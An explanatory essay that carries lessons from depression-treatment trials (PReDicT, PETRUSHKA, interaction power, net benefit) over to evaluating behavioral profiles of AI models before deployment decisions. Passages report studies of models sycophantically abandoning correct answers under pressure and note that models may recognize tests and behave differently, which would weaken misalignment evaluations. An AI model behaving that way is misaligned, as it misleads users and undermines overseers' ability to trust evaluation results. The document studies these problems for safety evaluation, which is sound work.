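*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a blog post, explains the problem with a trial of $N$ people split evenly between two treatments and two groups. The average effect is estimated by comparing two halves of the sample, so its standard error is $2\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, where $\sigma$ is the spread of outcomes. The interaction is estimated by comparing four quarters, which doubles the standard error to $4\sigma/\sqrt{N}$. If the interaction is also half the size of the average effect, its ratio to its standard error is a quarter as large, and the trial needs 4² = 16 times as many people to detect it as reliably. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect would have a 10% chance of detecting the interaction. Interaction estimates that did reach significance would be more than three times too large on average.

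The figure of 16 depends on the assumed size of the interaction. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction* relates the required sample size to whether an effect shrinks, disappears or reverses between groups. A is better in one group and B in the other only if $|b_3|/2 > |b_2|$. An interaction that large is easier to detect than the average difference between A and B.

The average difference between two good treatments is often close to zero. *Developing a multivariable prediction model to support personalized selection* reports no significant average differences among the main treatments for depression, and warns that single predictors of who needs which treatment tend to have small effects and produce false positives.

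A trial of treatment against no treatment needs about 350 patients to detect an average benefit of 0.3 standard deviations with 80% power. If one therapy is better than another by 0.15 standard deviations in half the patients and worse by 0.15 in the other half, the interaction is also 0.3, but detecting it takes about 1,400 patients. Simulations in *Sample Size Requirements for Multivariate Models to Predict Between-Patient Differences* suggest that researchers need at least 300 patients per treatment to detect worthwhile gains from matching patients to treatments, while Dillon and colleagues had 26 patients on bupropion.

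### The Princeton trial

A trial at Princeton University is large enough to seriously attempt to test whether a profile can pick the better intervention. *Protocol for a randomized trial to predict the efficacy* (Ding, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to recruit at least 1,500 US adults with symptoms of depression. After baseline tests, a computer randomly assigns each person to five weeks of online self-help based on either behavioral activation or cognitive restructuring, which teaches people to challenge negative thoughts. The main outcome is depression at week six.

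The team expects the two treatments to depend on different kinds of learning. In behavioral activation, people learn how rewarding and tiring activities are by trying them, so it should suit someone who expects little pleasure or too much effort but enjoys activities after starting them. Cognitive restructuring changes beliefs through reasoning, so it should work better for people whose gut reactions change when their beliefs do.

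The tests are designed to measure these differences. One is an updated version of the effort game that Berwian and colleagues used to study relapse. It adds ratings of how pleasant a reward feels, so that the team can separate expected from actual pleasure. In another, people learn that made-up words with one ending lead to pleasant pictures and words with another ending lead to unpleasant ones. They are then told that the link has reversed, and a reaction-time test measures whether their automatic responses reverse too.

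In a pilot with 39 people, the effort game's two fitted parameters had one-week reliabilities of 0.82 and 0.87, far above the averages from other games. With so few people, the reliability estimated at 0.82 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.68 to 0.90. The team has since made the game easier because people with depression were avoiding the hardest options, so the final version's reliability may differ.

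Ding and colleagues state that no prior evidence links their main task measures to the outcomes of these two treatments. They therefore randomly assign people in a 2:1 ratio to a training set and a held-out test set. They can explore the training data, but they must preregister their hypotheses and code before they open the test data. They will first build a prediction from clinical and demographic information, then check whether adding each game improves it. This is the right comparison because a clinic already has the clinical information.

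The sample size is less well matched to the question. The team calculated that it needed 875 people to build a model that predicts who will respond, not to detect an interaction. If a fifth of 1,500 people drop out, a 2:1 split leaves about 800 for training and 400 for testing. If one score divided those 400 people in half, the trial would have 80% power only if each treatment were better than the other by about 0.28 standard deviations in the half it suited. Earlier trials found that the whole self-help program had small to modest benefits over control conditions, so differences that large between two of its parts seem unlikely. A null result would therefore rule out only a strong moderator. The team plans to calculate the power of the test set after building its models.

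To judge a matching rule, the team will predict each person's outcome under both treatments. Some people will have received the treatment predicted to work better for them by chance, and the rule passes if they end up less depressed than the others. A rule can pass this test even if it is no better than giving everyone the same treatment. In the invented example, a profile with 60% accuracy would pass because matched models would improve by 5.5 points and mismatched ones by 4.5, but using A everywhere would work just as well as following the profile. The problem is smaller when the two treatments are equally good on average, but the analysis should still compare the rule with giving everyone the better treatment.

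The team had published no results by early December 2026. The trial's registry entry, *Behavioral Study to Predict the Efficacy of a Self-Help Tool*, was last updated in April 2025. It lists recruitment as closed and December 2025 as the planned completion date.

### When a moderator does not change the choice

*Prediction of Treatment Benefit With Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression* (Schefft, Stuke and colleagues, 2026), which found a moderator, used ordinary clinical information from 1,589 people in five randomized trials. The researchers fitted a regression with 12 predictors and their interactions with treatment to two of the trials, then applied it unchanged to the other three.

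Initial depression severity was the clearest moderator. Each extra point on a 27-point scale was associated with 0.16 points more benefit from online therapy. In the three new trials, people with higher predicted benefit tended to benefit more, but the difference in benefit between the top and bottom quarters was statistically clear in only one.

The model still gave no reason to withhold therapy. Predicted benefit rises with severity at a slope of 0.16, and the equation contains practically no other treatment effect, so the benefit reaches zero only at a severity of about zero. The trials used to build the model enrolled nobody below 5. In all the samples, even the people with the lowest predicted benefit improved more with therapy than without it. Schefft and colleagues calculated that withholding therapy from the bottom quarter would leave average outcomes the same or worse. Severity might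 still help a clinic with too few places decide whom to treat first.

### Identical copies

Lorenzo-Luaces, Peipert and colleagues (2021) explain in *Personalized Medicine and Cognitive Behavioral Therapies for Depression* that moderators are hard to study partly because researchers can't cleanly give one patient two treatments. By the time the patient starts the second therapy, the first therapy and the passage of time have already changed them.

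AI researchers don't have this problem. They can measure the profile of a checkpoint, copy it, apply intervention A to one copy and B to another, and leave a third alone. No copy is affected by what happened to the others. For each model $i$, they observe A's advantage directly:

$$D_i = Y_i(A) - Y_i(B) = b_2 + b_3 P_i + \text{error}$$

They can then test the interaction by checking whether $D$ rises or falls with the profile.

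The subtraction removes anything that makes a model better or worse under both interventions. If the two copies' results correlate at $r$ across models, one checkpoint provides as much information about the interaction as $2/(1-r)$ patients who each receive one treatment. At $r = 0.8$, that is ten patients. Researchers should still repeat each fine-tuning run with different random seeds, because two runs of the same procedure can produce different models.

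The design still needs many models. Suppose A's advantage varies with a standard deviation of 10 points among models with the same score. Detecting the 10-point interaction in the example with 80% power takes about 34 independent models, and detecting a 5-point interaction takes about 128.

### The closest studies of language models

No published study appears to have fitted behavioral phenotypes to several language models, tried at least two interventions on each model, and tested whether the phenotype predicted which intervention worked better. A few studies have done parts of this.

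Pokharel and Agrawal (2026), in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, come closest by sorting failures into types before comparing remedies. They asked three models factual questions in six languages, then challenged the answers, for instance by claiming that most people disagreed. They called giving up a correct answer "true sycophancy" and giving up a wrong one "uninformed deference". True sycophancy made up 36% of Llama 3.1 8B's changed answers on one dataset and 54% of Qwen 2.5 7B's on another.

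They expected that different failure types might need different remedies, and tested four prompts. One told the model to resist pressure, one reframed the question as someone else's, one asked the model to reason step by step, and one asked it to reason in English first. The two reasoning prompts worked better than the other two for every failure type and every model. As with severity in the therapy trials, knowing the failure type did not change which kind of intervention to use.

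The types would also be hard to use in deployment, because assigning one requires knowing the correct answer. And stopping a model from changing a wrong answer isn't clearly an improvement, since the new answer may be right.

Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, measured this tradeoff. They told 23 open-weight models from 19 families that several other models all disagreed with their answer. Each model received all six mitigations, once when the group was wrong and once when it was right, which is close to the copied-checkpoint design. On a general-knowledge test, reflection, the strongest method from earlier work, raised the share of correct answers that models kept by 7.9 points but lowered the share of corrections they accepted by 15.3 points. Asking for reasoning first improved both measures on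 subjects where the models could work out the answer themselves.

Hussain and Nielbo were looking for a trade-off shared by all the methods, but their data could also support a first test of matching methods to models. The models ranked almost identically on two multiple-choice tests in their susceptibility to a group that is wrong (a correlation of 0.97), so this susceptibility is repeatable, at least across similar tasks. A researcher could measure it on one test and check whether it predicts the relative benefit of two mitigations on the other. With 23 models, the analysis would have 80% power only for a correlation of about 0.55 or more, and including models from the same family would reduce its power further.

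Matching interventions to models can help only if interventions affect models differently, and other studies show that they do. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), steering against sycophancy made three models more or less safe depending on the model and the benchmark. In *MIRA* (2026), a fixed prompt meant to improve answers to medical questions improved one measure for four of five models, but DeepSeek responded badly. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (Góral, Winkels and Basart, 2025) found that one steering method improved honesty in six of seven models. In *Alignment Backfire* (2026), a safety instruction that helped in English backfired in Japanese, but only for Llama.

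*Reading, Not Manipulating* (2026) compares options similar to those a developer would face. For Qwen3-VL, a model that reads images as well as text, a safety prompt cut successful attacks from 41% to 24% but raised false refusals from 3% to 22%. Fine-tuning and steering barely changed the rate of successful attacks. Each approach had different weaknesses in the two model families tested.

The researchers learned about these differences by trying the interventions, so the results do not show that anyone could have predicted them from a profile. With only five models, it is too easy to find an explanation afterwards. DeepSeek has a 40% chance of ranking first or last on an unrelated trait, so a researcher who checked ten traits would probably find several that seemed to explain its bad response.

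### Few families and changing interventions

A researcher can make thousands of checkpoints but not many independent model families. If four-fifths of the variation lies between families, ten families with 20 checkpoints each are equivalent to about 12 independent models by the earlier formula for repeated runs, well short of the 34 in the example. The requirement is easier to meet for a developer who only wants to choose interventions for fine-tuned versions of one base model. A convincing test is probably most feasible in that case, though the result might not apply to any other base model.

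The interventions also change from model to model, unlike bupropion, which is the same molecule in every trial. A developer has to rebuild a steering vector for each new network, and a prompt can stay the same while its effect changes. *Seeing Is Not Perceiving* (2026), which used language models as stand-ins for consumers, found that adding research evidence to the prompt helped some model generations much more than others. The test should therefore hold out whole model families and use models released after the researchers fixed the matching rule.

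### Trying both interventions instead

Because models can be copied, developers also have a strong alternative to the profile. They can often try each intervention on a separate copy and keep the better one. Suppose the models in the example fail on 20% of tasks before any intervention. With 500 test tasks per copy, a developer would pick the better intervention about 98% of the time and cut the failure rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. Using a profile with 70% accuracy would cut it by 6.0 points on average.

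A profile could still save money when there are many candidate interventions or when each one requires an expensive training run. It could also help with rare failures. If one intervention leaves a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 tasks and another leaves 1 in 20,000, a developer must test each copy on about 100,000 tasks to pick the better intervention nine times out of ten. But validating the profile would take similar testing on dozens of models, and the developer would recover that cost only if the profile kept working for later generations of models.

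## What happened when test results guided treatment

A forecast helps a patient only if someone acts on it and the action works. *The clinical effectiveness of using a predictive algorithm to guide antidepressant treatment* (Browning, Bilderbeck and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomized trial, PReDicT, that tested both conditions at once in 913 depressed patients in the UK, Spain, Germany, France and the Netherlands.

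### The face test

Depressed people tend to see ambiguous faces as less happy than other people do. Antidepressants seem to shift this tendency within days, well before mood improves. If a patient's judgments have not shifted after a week, the drug may not be working.

In the test, patients saw each face for half a second and named the emotion it showed, such as happiness, fear or anger. The emotions appeared at ten levels of intensity. Patients took this test and filled in a 16-item depression questionnaire before starting the drug and again a week later. An algorithm used the changes to predict whether the patient would respond, meaning that symptoms would fall by at least half.

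The algorithm was a support vector machine, a general-purpose classifier. It represents each patient as a point, with one coordinate for each score, and finds the boundary that best separates past responders from nonresponders. It does not estimate a learning rate or any other parameter of a mental process, so PReDicT tested the clinical use of behavioral data but not of a behavioral phenotype.

Browning, Kingslake and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting treatment response to antidepressant medication using early changes in emotional processing*, built the classifier on 57 patients. They tried 18 combinations of tasks and scores, with accuracies from 46% to 79%. The version they chose was right for 77% of patients when tested on each one after training on the others. In 239 new patients its accuracy fell to 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Choosing from 18 versions on so few patients probably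 explains much of the drop.

A later study, *Do antidepressants change our interpretations of facial emotions?* (McKenzie, Bone and colleagues, 2026), raises a question about the theory behind the PReDicT test. It analyzed 462 people who had recovered from depression after long-term treatment. Those who switched to a placebo judged about as many faces happy as those who stayed on antidepressants, both 12 and 52 weeks later. This is only weak evidence against the test, because the test relies on changes in the first week of treatment in people who are still depressed.

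### What PReDicT found

All the patients were about to start an antidepressant, most of them with a family doctor. Browning and colleagues randomized 460 to guided care and 453 to usual care. Both groups took the face test, but only the clinicians in the guided group learned the results. If the test predicted that a patient would not respond, the clinician received advice to raise the dose, switch drugs or add a second drug. The clinician could ignore this advice. Patients with a poor result took the test again a week later.

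| Outcome | Guided care | Usual care | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response at week 8 (main outcome) | 55.9% | 51.8% | 0.25 |
| Remission at week 8 | 35.2% | 36.2% | 0.79 |
| Response at week 8, rated by an observer | 57.6% | 58.4% | 0.81 |
| Fall in anxiety score at week 8 | 6.1 points | 5.4 points | 0.04 |
| Improvement in daily functioning at week 24 | 9.7 points | 7.5 points | 0.004 |
| Improvement in daily functioning at week 48 | 10.3 points | 9.6 points | 0.35 |

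The odds ratio for the main outcome was 1.18, with a 95% interval from 0.89 to 1.56. That interval corresponds to a range from roughly 3 fewer to 11 more responders per 100 patients. The trial's preset threshold for a difference worth detecting was 10 per 100.

Browning and colleagues see the anxiety and functioning results as initial support for personalized treatment. They argue that depression scores are a fairly insensitive measure of what these drugs do for patients in primary care. They also expected the advantage in functioning to fade, because the test was meant to help patients find an effective treatment sooner rather than to make the drugs more effective.

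The anxiety result is weak. It was one of 13 secondary comparisons, and it was no longer significant among patients who joined after the researchers had updated the algorithm (P = 0.15). The functioning result remained significant in that group (P = 0.037), so it is harder to attribute to chance. But the effect was small, about 0.2 standard deviations, and only 58% of the patients provided data for it. Patients also rated themselves and could work out which group they were in.

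Even a real gain in functioning would not show that the predictions were useful. *The cost-effectiveness of predictive algorithm guided primary antidepressant treatment* (Perić, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) mentions that patients in the guided group could see their test results and, from week 4, follow their symptom scores. In interviews, some said that this feedback encouraged them to manage their depression more actively. Guided patients also changed treatment early more often, which might have helped even if the test had picked the wrong people. A third group with randomly assigned warnings would have separated these effects from any benefit of the predictions themselves.

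Perić and colleagues found almost identical gains in health-related quality of life in the two groups (0.139 and 0.140 on a scale where 1 is full health). The test cost €93 per patient. From a healthcare perspective, it had a 53% chance of being cost-effective at a commonly cited European threshold and about an 80% chance in the UK. Both groups improved more than Perić and colleagues would expect from standard care, possibly because everyone filled in regular questionnaires, in which case monitoring may have helped patients more than the algorithm did.

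The trial's sponsor owns the algorithm, and several of the researchers, including Browning, held shares in the company. This is some reason to be cautious about the favorable reading of the secondary results, but the researchers had published their analysis plan and reported the main result plainly.

### How the effect was diluted

PReDicT could have failed because the test was inaccurate, because clinicians did not act on its results, or because the changes they made did not help. The published figures can be used to estimate how much each problem mattered.

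According to the supplement to *The Clinical Effectiveness of Using a Predictive Algorithm to Guide Antidepressant Treatment*, the test was right for 57.5% of patients in usual care. It correctly identified 73% of responders but only 40% of nonresponders. About 48% of the usual-care group did not respond, so the test correctly flagged 19% of the group as nonresponders and wrongly flagged another 14%. It therefore flagged about a third of the patients, 57% of whom did not respond.

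Clinicians changed the treatment of 65% of flagged patients within two weeks, compared with 20% of similar patients in usual care. A favorable prediction made almost no difference to prescribing (15% against 16%). The test flagged a third of the guided group and led to an extra change for 45% of those patients, or about 15% of the whole group. The other 85% had the treatment they would have had anyway.

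To raise the response rate by 10 points, two-thirds of those extra changes would have had to turn a nonresponder into a responder. If the test had flagged half the patients, 44% would have had to. But only 57% of flagged patients were going to do badly, so clinicians could not have reached two-thirds unless they could tell which warnings were false.

The same reasoning gives a general formula for the gain in response rate:

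$$\text{gain} = f\,u\,\big(s\,r - (1-s)\,h\big)$$

Here $f$ is the share of patients flagged, $u$ is the extra share of flagged patients whose treatment changes, and $s$ is the share of flagged patients who would otherwise do badly. $r$ is the chance that a change rescues such a patient, and $h$ is the chance that it harms a patient who would have responded. With $f = 0.33$, $u = 0.45$ and $s = 0.57$, the largest possible gain is 8.5 points, if every change works and none does harm.

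The real value of $r$ was probably far below 1, because most of the changes were dose increases. Almost half of flagged patients got a higher dose after the first week, while only 7% switched to another drug. Browning and colleagues note doubts about whether raising the dose of common antidepressants helps. The test was only prognostic, so clinicians could not use it to predict which change would work better.

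If a treatment change rescues one in five of the patients who need it and harms nobody, the gain is 1.7 points. A trial would need about 27,000 patients to detect that gain with 80% power, and PReDicT had outcomes for about 780. On the same assumption, a perfect test would raise the gain only to 4.3 points if clinicians still acted on the same share of warnings. To produce the observed gain of 4.1 points, the extra changes would have had to rescue nearly half of the patients who needed help, so at least part of the gain was probably luck.

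The difference between the groups may also have shrunk because the same clinicians could treat patients in both. A doctor who got used to raising doses early for guided patients might have started doing the same for the others.

### PETRUSHKA: choosing the drug at the start

The PReDicT test starts with whatever drug the clinician has prescribed. PETRUSHKA, a tool developed at the University of Oxford, ranks antidepressants before the patient starts one, and it uses no behavioral task. Its inputs are age, sex and other background details; symptoms; past treatment; other illnesses and medicines; and the side effects the patient most wants to avoid (Ostinelli, Jaquiery and colleagues, 2025, *Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression*).

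The prediction of symptoms has two parts. The first estimates how severe the patient's symptoms would be after eight weeks on fluoxetine, using the health records of 187,757 people who took it. The second estimates how much better or worse this patient would do on another drug, using data from 130 trials with about 40,000 participants:

$$\text{outcome on drug X} = \text{outcome on fluoxetine} + \text{difference between X and fluoxetine}$$

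Only the second term can affect the ranking, and it works as a moderator because it varies with the patient's characteristics.

The final score gives equal weight to symptoms, the chance of stopping treatment, and side effects. For the last two, the tool uses average odds ratios between drugs, which are the same for every patient. If one drug causes more nausea than another on average, the tool predicts more nausea from it for everyone. Much of the personalization therefore comes from asking patients which side effects matter most to them. The tool then offers three drugs and hides their names until the patient and clinician have chosen one.

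*A Decision-Support System to Personalize Antidepressant Treatment in Major Depressive Disorder* (Cipriani, Fernandes and colleagues, March 2026) reports a randomized trial of the PETRUSHKA tool at 47 sites in the UK, Brazil and Canada. The main outcome was whether patients were still taking the prescribed drug after eight weeks. By then, 17% of the PETRUSHKA group had stopped, compared with 27% of the usual-care group (relative risk 0.62, 95% interval 0.44 to 0.88). Side effects led 9% of the PETRUSHKA group and 16% of the usual-care group to stop.

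Symptoms did not differ between the groups at week 8. By week 24, the PETRUSHKA group scored about 1.9 points lower on a 27-point depression scale, but only 129 people in each group provided a score, or about 48% of those randomized. People who dropped out may have fared differently in the two groups, and both patients and clinicians knew who had used the tool. Cipriani and colleagues say that both problems limit the validity of their results. The result for stopping treatment is more reliable because it covers 493 of the 520 eligible patients.

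Knowing about the tool could still have affected whether patients stopped taking their drug. Someone who helped choose a drug may put up with more side effects before giving up on it. In HCPLive's interview *PETRUSHKA Tool Improves Antidepressant Continuation, With Andrea Cipriani, MD, PhD*, Cipriani acknowledged that the trial could not separate the benefit of better matching from that of involving patients in the decision. A double-blind trial now in preparation is meant to separate the two.

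PETRUSHKA might also have worked by moving everyone toward drugs that are easier to tolerate. Psychiatric Times' *Antidepressant Treatment Personalized by Preference, Not Pharmacogenomics* (2026) lists mirtazapine, escitalopram and vortioxetine as the top choices with PETRUSHKA, and sertraline, citalopram and fluoxetine as the most common in usual care. As in the earlier matching example, a fairer comparison would include a group in which every patient gets the same good default drug.

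The same article reports a clear benefit in primary care, where 16% of patients stopped treatment with the tool and 28% without it, but no significant difference among patients of psychiatrists. Cipriani and colleagues, and Gregory Simon in the journal's editorial, suggest that psychiatrists need the tool less. They may be right, but the trial provides almost no evidence for this. The primary-care figures cover 460 of the 493 patients, which leaves 33 for psychiatrists, and only eight of those stopped treatment. Simon's editorial is titled "Picking antidepressants—patient preferences beat biomarkers", although the trial did not compare preferences with biomarkers.

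The University of Oxford's *Digital tool that personalises antidepressant treatment significantly improves outcomes* (2026) calls PETRUSHKA the first clinical prediction tool in mental health to prove effective. The trial supports the claim that using the tool helps patients stay on treatment, but it is still unknown whether the predictions themselves contribute to this effect.

Genetic tests have produced a similar pattern. *A large trial of genotype-guided antidepressant prescribing finds no early benefit* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a trial in which gene-guided prescribing did not improve symptoms after three months, but more of the guided patients were in remission at six months.

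### The same links in an AI company

A behavioral profile of an AI system would have to meet the same three conditions as the PReDicT test: it must flag the right systems, engineers must act on the warning, and their response must work better than what they would have done anyway. Improving the profile does little if engineers rarely act on it or if their response is barely better than what they would have done without it.

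Clinicians in PReDicT mostly made the easiest change available, which was to raise the dose of the same drug. Similarly, an engineer who learns that an AI system is likely to mislead users may add a sentence to its prompt rather than retrain it, because retraining would delay the release. A study that recorded only the profile's accuracy would not show which change people made in response to it.

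Some of these problems are easier to solve for AI systems. A developer can block a release until someone has applied the remedy, and can estimate both $r$ and $h$ beforehand by trying the remedy on copies of flagged systems. Random warnings are also easy to add. If teams that receive random warnings end up with systems as safe as those of teams that receive real ones, the benefit comes from the extra attention and not from the profile. The developer should randomize whole teams, since engineers who handle both kinds of system could carry habits from one to the other.

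## What to require before a profile informs a deployment decision

How much evidence a profile needs depends on how it will be used. If a fitted learning rate is wrong, a researcher who uses it to plan the next experiment loses a few days, but a developer who uses it to decide to switch off monitoring could expose users to harm. Medical regulators have the same problem with blood tests and scans, and they judge each measurement for a stated use.

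### One measurement, several uses

The usual vocabulary comes from the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), which classifies biomarkers for drug development. A "context of use" is a full statement of how people will use a tool and for what purpose. A measurement is "fit-for-purpose" if its validation is sufficient for that use.

The group separates analytical validation, which concerns a test's technical performance, from clinical validation, which shows that the test identifies or predicts what it should. Clinical utility is the further conclusion that using the test improves health or provides useful information. For a behavioral phenotype, parameter recovery and retesting are part of analytical validation, while checking whether the phenotype forecasts misconduct is part of clinical validation. Evidence of utility would show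 that developers make better decisions when they have the profile.

The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group advises researchers to first state the purpose and setting in which a biomarker will be used, because the benefits and risks of that use determine how much evidence is needed. Using a biomarker to pick high-risk patients for a trial requires less certainty than using it in place of a health outcome to approve a drug.

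A context of use for an AI system could read: "For customer-service agents built on this checkpoint, with this standing prompt and access to the payments tool, auditors use the average score over ten wordings of the bandit game to choose which agents to examine first." Using the same score to waive the audit would require new evidence.

### Why a test on the original data is not enough

The clearest warning about prediction rules comes from schizophrenia research. In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024) used data from 1,513 patients in five international trials of antipsychotic drugs. They used machine learning to predict which patients would be in remission after four weeks, based on 217 predictors that included symptoms, psychiatric history and blood tests. None of the predictors was a fitted learning or choice parameter,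 but the problem they found applies to any forecast.

| How they tested the rule | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| On the same patients they used to build it | 0.72 |
| On held-out patients from the same trial | 0.60 |
| On patients from a different trial | 0.54 |
| Built on four trials, tested on the fifth | 0.54 |

When Chekroud and colleagues applied a rule from one trial to another, only 3 of 20 tests did better than guessing, which scores 0.50. Adding data from more trials didn't help. They suggest that the patients may have differed too much between trials, that the trials may have lacked the most useful data, or that outcomes may depend on details of how each trial was run. A program cannot learn the effect of these details from one trial because they are the same for every patient in it.

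Randomly splitting 200 fine-tuned copies of one base model into a training set and a test set is equivalent to the second row. All 200 copies share the developer's training methods, so this test cannot show whether the rule depends on those methods, but a test on another developer's models would.

Later studies are more encouraging. *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* describes prediction rules for two groups of people with psychosis, 594 with established schizophrenia and 323 in a first episode. Rules built to predict remission in one group had a balanced accuracy of 63.5% to 65.7% in the other, about the same as in their own group. *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning* reports that 384 patients were enough to build a rule that generalized when it used 33 informative predictors, but even 1,414 were not enough when many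 uninformative predictors were added. The large number of predictors may therefore explain part of Chekroud and colleagues' result, although their method was meant to limit that problem. A developer would probably do better to test a few parameters chosen in advance than to search hundreds of scores.

A forecast that works in new research volunteers may still fail in ordinary clinics, where patients can differ from those in research cohorts, as *Generalizability of clinical prediction models in mental health* points out. AI systems have a similar gap between test conversations and real ones, and it is worse when models recognize tests.

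### Two medical checklists

In the *TRIPOD+AI statement*, Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) provide a 27-item checklist for reporting studies of prediction models. They write that "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model" and prefer the word "evaluation". A prediction model that worked in one hospital still needs checking in the next. Under the checklist, researchers should report the model's intended users and purpose, any differences between the data used to build it and the data used to test it, and enough detail for others to apply it.

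The documentation for a fitted profile has to include the model version, the full prompt, the decoding and reasoning settings, how rewards were coded, and the equation with its limits and priors.

Collins and colleagues stress that their checklist does not measure quality, since a researcher can fully report a bad study. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides 34 questions for judging quality, 16 about building a prediction model and 18 about evaluating it. Several of these questions reveal problems in the AI studies described earlier.

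- Would the predictors be available when someone needs the forecast? Pokharel and Agrawal's types of sycophancy would not be, because assigning one requires knowing the correct answer.
- Did the people judging the outcome do so without knowing the predictors? In the dilemmas study by Chiu and colleagues, one language model labeled both the values behind each action and whether the action involved power-seeking.
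- Did researchers keep test data out of the development of the rule? Sibling checkpoints on both sides of a split can leak information even if no single checkpoint appears twice.
- If they used cross-validation, did they repeat every step of development each time? A researcher who picks the best equation using all the models, and then cross-validates only the cutoff, will get an optimistic result.

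Moons and colleagues also ask whether the evaluation measured calibration and net benefit as well as the ability to separate cases. Calibration means, for example, that about 20% of the systems given a 20% risk of failure do fail.

Psychiatric researchers rarely meet these standards. *Electronic health records and stratified psychiatry* cites a review that used the earlier version of PROBAST to assess 153 machine-learning applications in mental health. Only one had a low risk of bias, and only 13.7% attempted a test on outside data.

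### What AI bodies ask of evaluations

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It calls for developers of the most capable models to run evaluations with external validity, meaning that the results are a suitable guide to behavior outside the test, and to check that their safety mitigations work as planned. The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2023, recommends that organizations demonstrate performance in conditions similar to deployment and document how far the results generalize.

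Both documents therefore call for evidence that connects test results with real use. Neither sets a minimum forecast accuracy or calls for evidence that a measurement can show which of two mitigations will work better.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims about misalignment, none of which is about using a measured tendency to choose a mitigation. Two of the claims are that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe, widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic bases the second claim partly on experience with earlier models and an assessment of the current ones. It lists as limitations that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes and that their tendencies may change suddenly with scale.

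In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because the safeguards or alignment training were good. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

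That last doubt, about sensitivity, applies equally to a behavioral profile. A clean result provides little reassurance if a dangerous model would also have passed the test. The review was itself limited, because Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

Developers need to define in advance what counts as a pass, because a reviewer can agree with them about the danger and still disagree about whether a result should trigger action. A second review, with much more access to company data, shows how this can happen. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but they thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

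### How a fairly accurate test can still be the wrong choice

Suppose a developer has 100 models, and 10 of them would behave unsafely in use. A profile flags 80% of the unsafe models (its sensitivity) and passes 70% of the safe ones (its specificity).

| | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 27 | 35 |
| Passed | 2 | 63 | 65 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

A flagged model has a 23% chance of being unsafe, and a model that passes has a 3% chance. Whether that is good enough depends on how bad it is to miss an unsafe model compared with putting an unnecessary safeguard on a safe one. Net benefit combines the two:

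$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{N} - \frac{FP}{N}\cdot\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

Here $N$ is the number of models, $TP$ the number of unsafe models flagged, and $FP$ the number of safe models flagged. The risk threshold $p_t$ is the chance of unsafe behavior at which the developer would be indifferent between adding the safeguard and leaving it off. A threshold of 10% means that missing an unsafe model is nine times as bad as safeguarding a safe one, and at 2% it is 49 times as bad.

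At a 10% threshold, the profile's net benefit is 0.08 − 0.27 × (0.10/0.90) = 0.05. If the developer safeguards every model instead, the net benefit is 0.10 − 0.90 × (0.10/0.90) = 0.

| Policy | Net benefit at a 10% threshold | Net benefit at a 2% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard no models | 0 | 0 |
| Safeguard flagged models | 0.05 | 0.074 |
| Safeguard every model | 0 | 0.082 |

At the 10% threshold, using the profile is the best policy. Its net benefit of 0.05 is equivalent to catching five unsafe models in every hundred with no false alarms. At a 2% threshold, the developer should ignore the profile and safeguard every model, because even a model that passes has a 3.1% chance of being unsafe. A flagged model has a 22.9% chance, so this profile helps only if the threshold is between 3.1% and 22.9%. The developer should safeguard every model if the threshold is below that range and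 none if it is above.

The threshold should also reflect how well the safeguard works. PReDicT showed that a correct warning achieves little if the response to it is weak. If two safeguards have the same side effects, the weaker one is worth adding only at a higher risk.

Some researchers use a fixed pass mark instead. *Predicting conversion to psychosis using machine learning* puts the level generally considered necessary for clinical use at 80% for both predictive values, meaning that at least 80% of positive results and of negative results are correct. The profile in the example fails because only 23% of its flags are correct. To reach 80% with the same sensitivity, it could wrongly flag at most 2 of the 90 safe models. Yet the profile is clearly useful at a 10% threshold, so a fixed pass mark can rule out a test that would improve decisions.

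The base rate also matters, as the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group emphasizes for medical tests. If only 1% of models were unsafe, a flagged model would have a 2.6% chance of being unsafe. At the 10% threshold, safeguarding the flagged models would have a net benefit of −0.025, which is worse than safeguarding none. A developer who validates a profile on a collection with many deliberately bad models has to recalculate these figures for ordinary releases, using their base rate, before applying the profile to them.

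All these figures assume the developer knows the sensitivity. If the estimate of 80% came from catching 8 of 10 unsafe models, the true value could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. At 44%, the net benefit at the 10% threshold would be 0.014 instead of 0.05.

### A standard for four uses

The table lists proposed tests that a profile should pass before each use. The exact thresholds are judgments, and developers should make them stricter when mistakes would do more harm.

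| Context of use | Evidence | Pass criterion | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring: suggesting hypotheses about how a system learns or chooses | Parameter recovery, simulated choices, retests with equivalent prompts | The fitted model reproduces the main patterns of choice, and reliability across the systems compared is above about 0.5 | The description covers only the version and settings tested |
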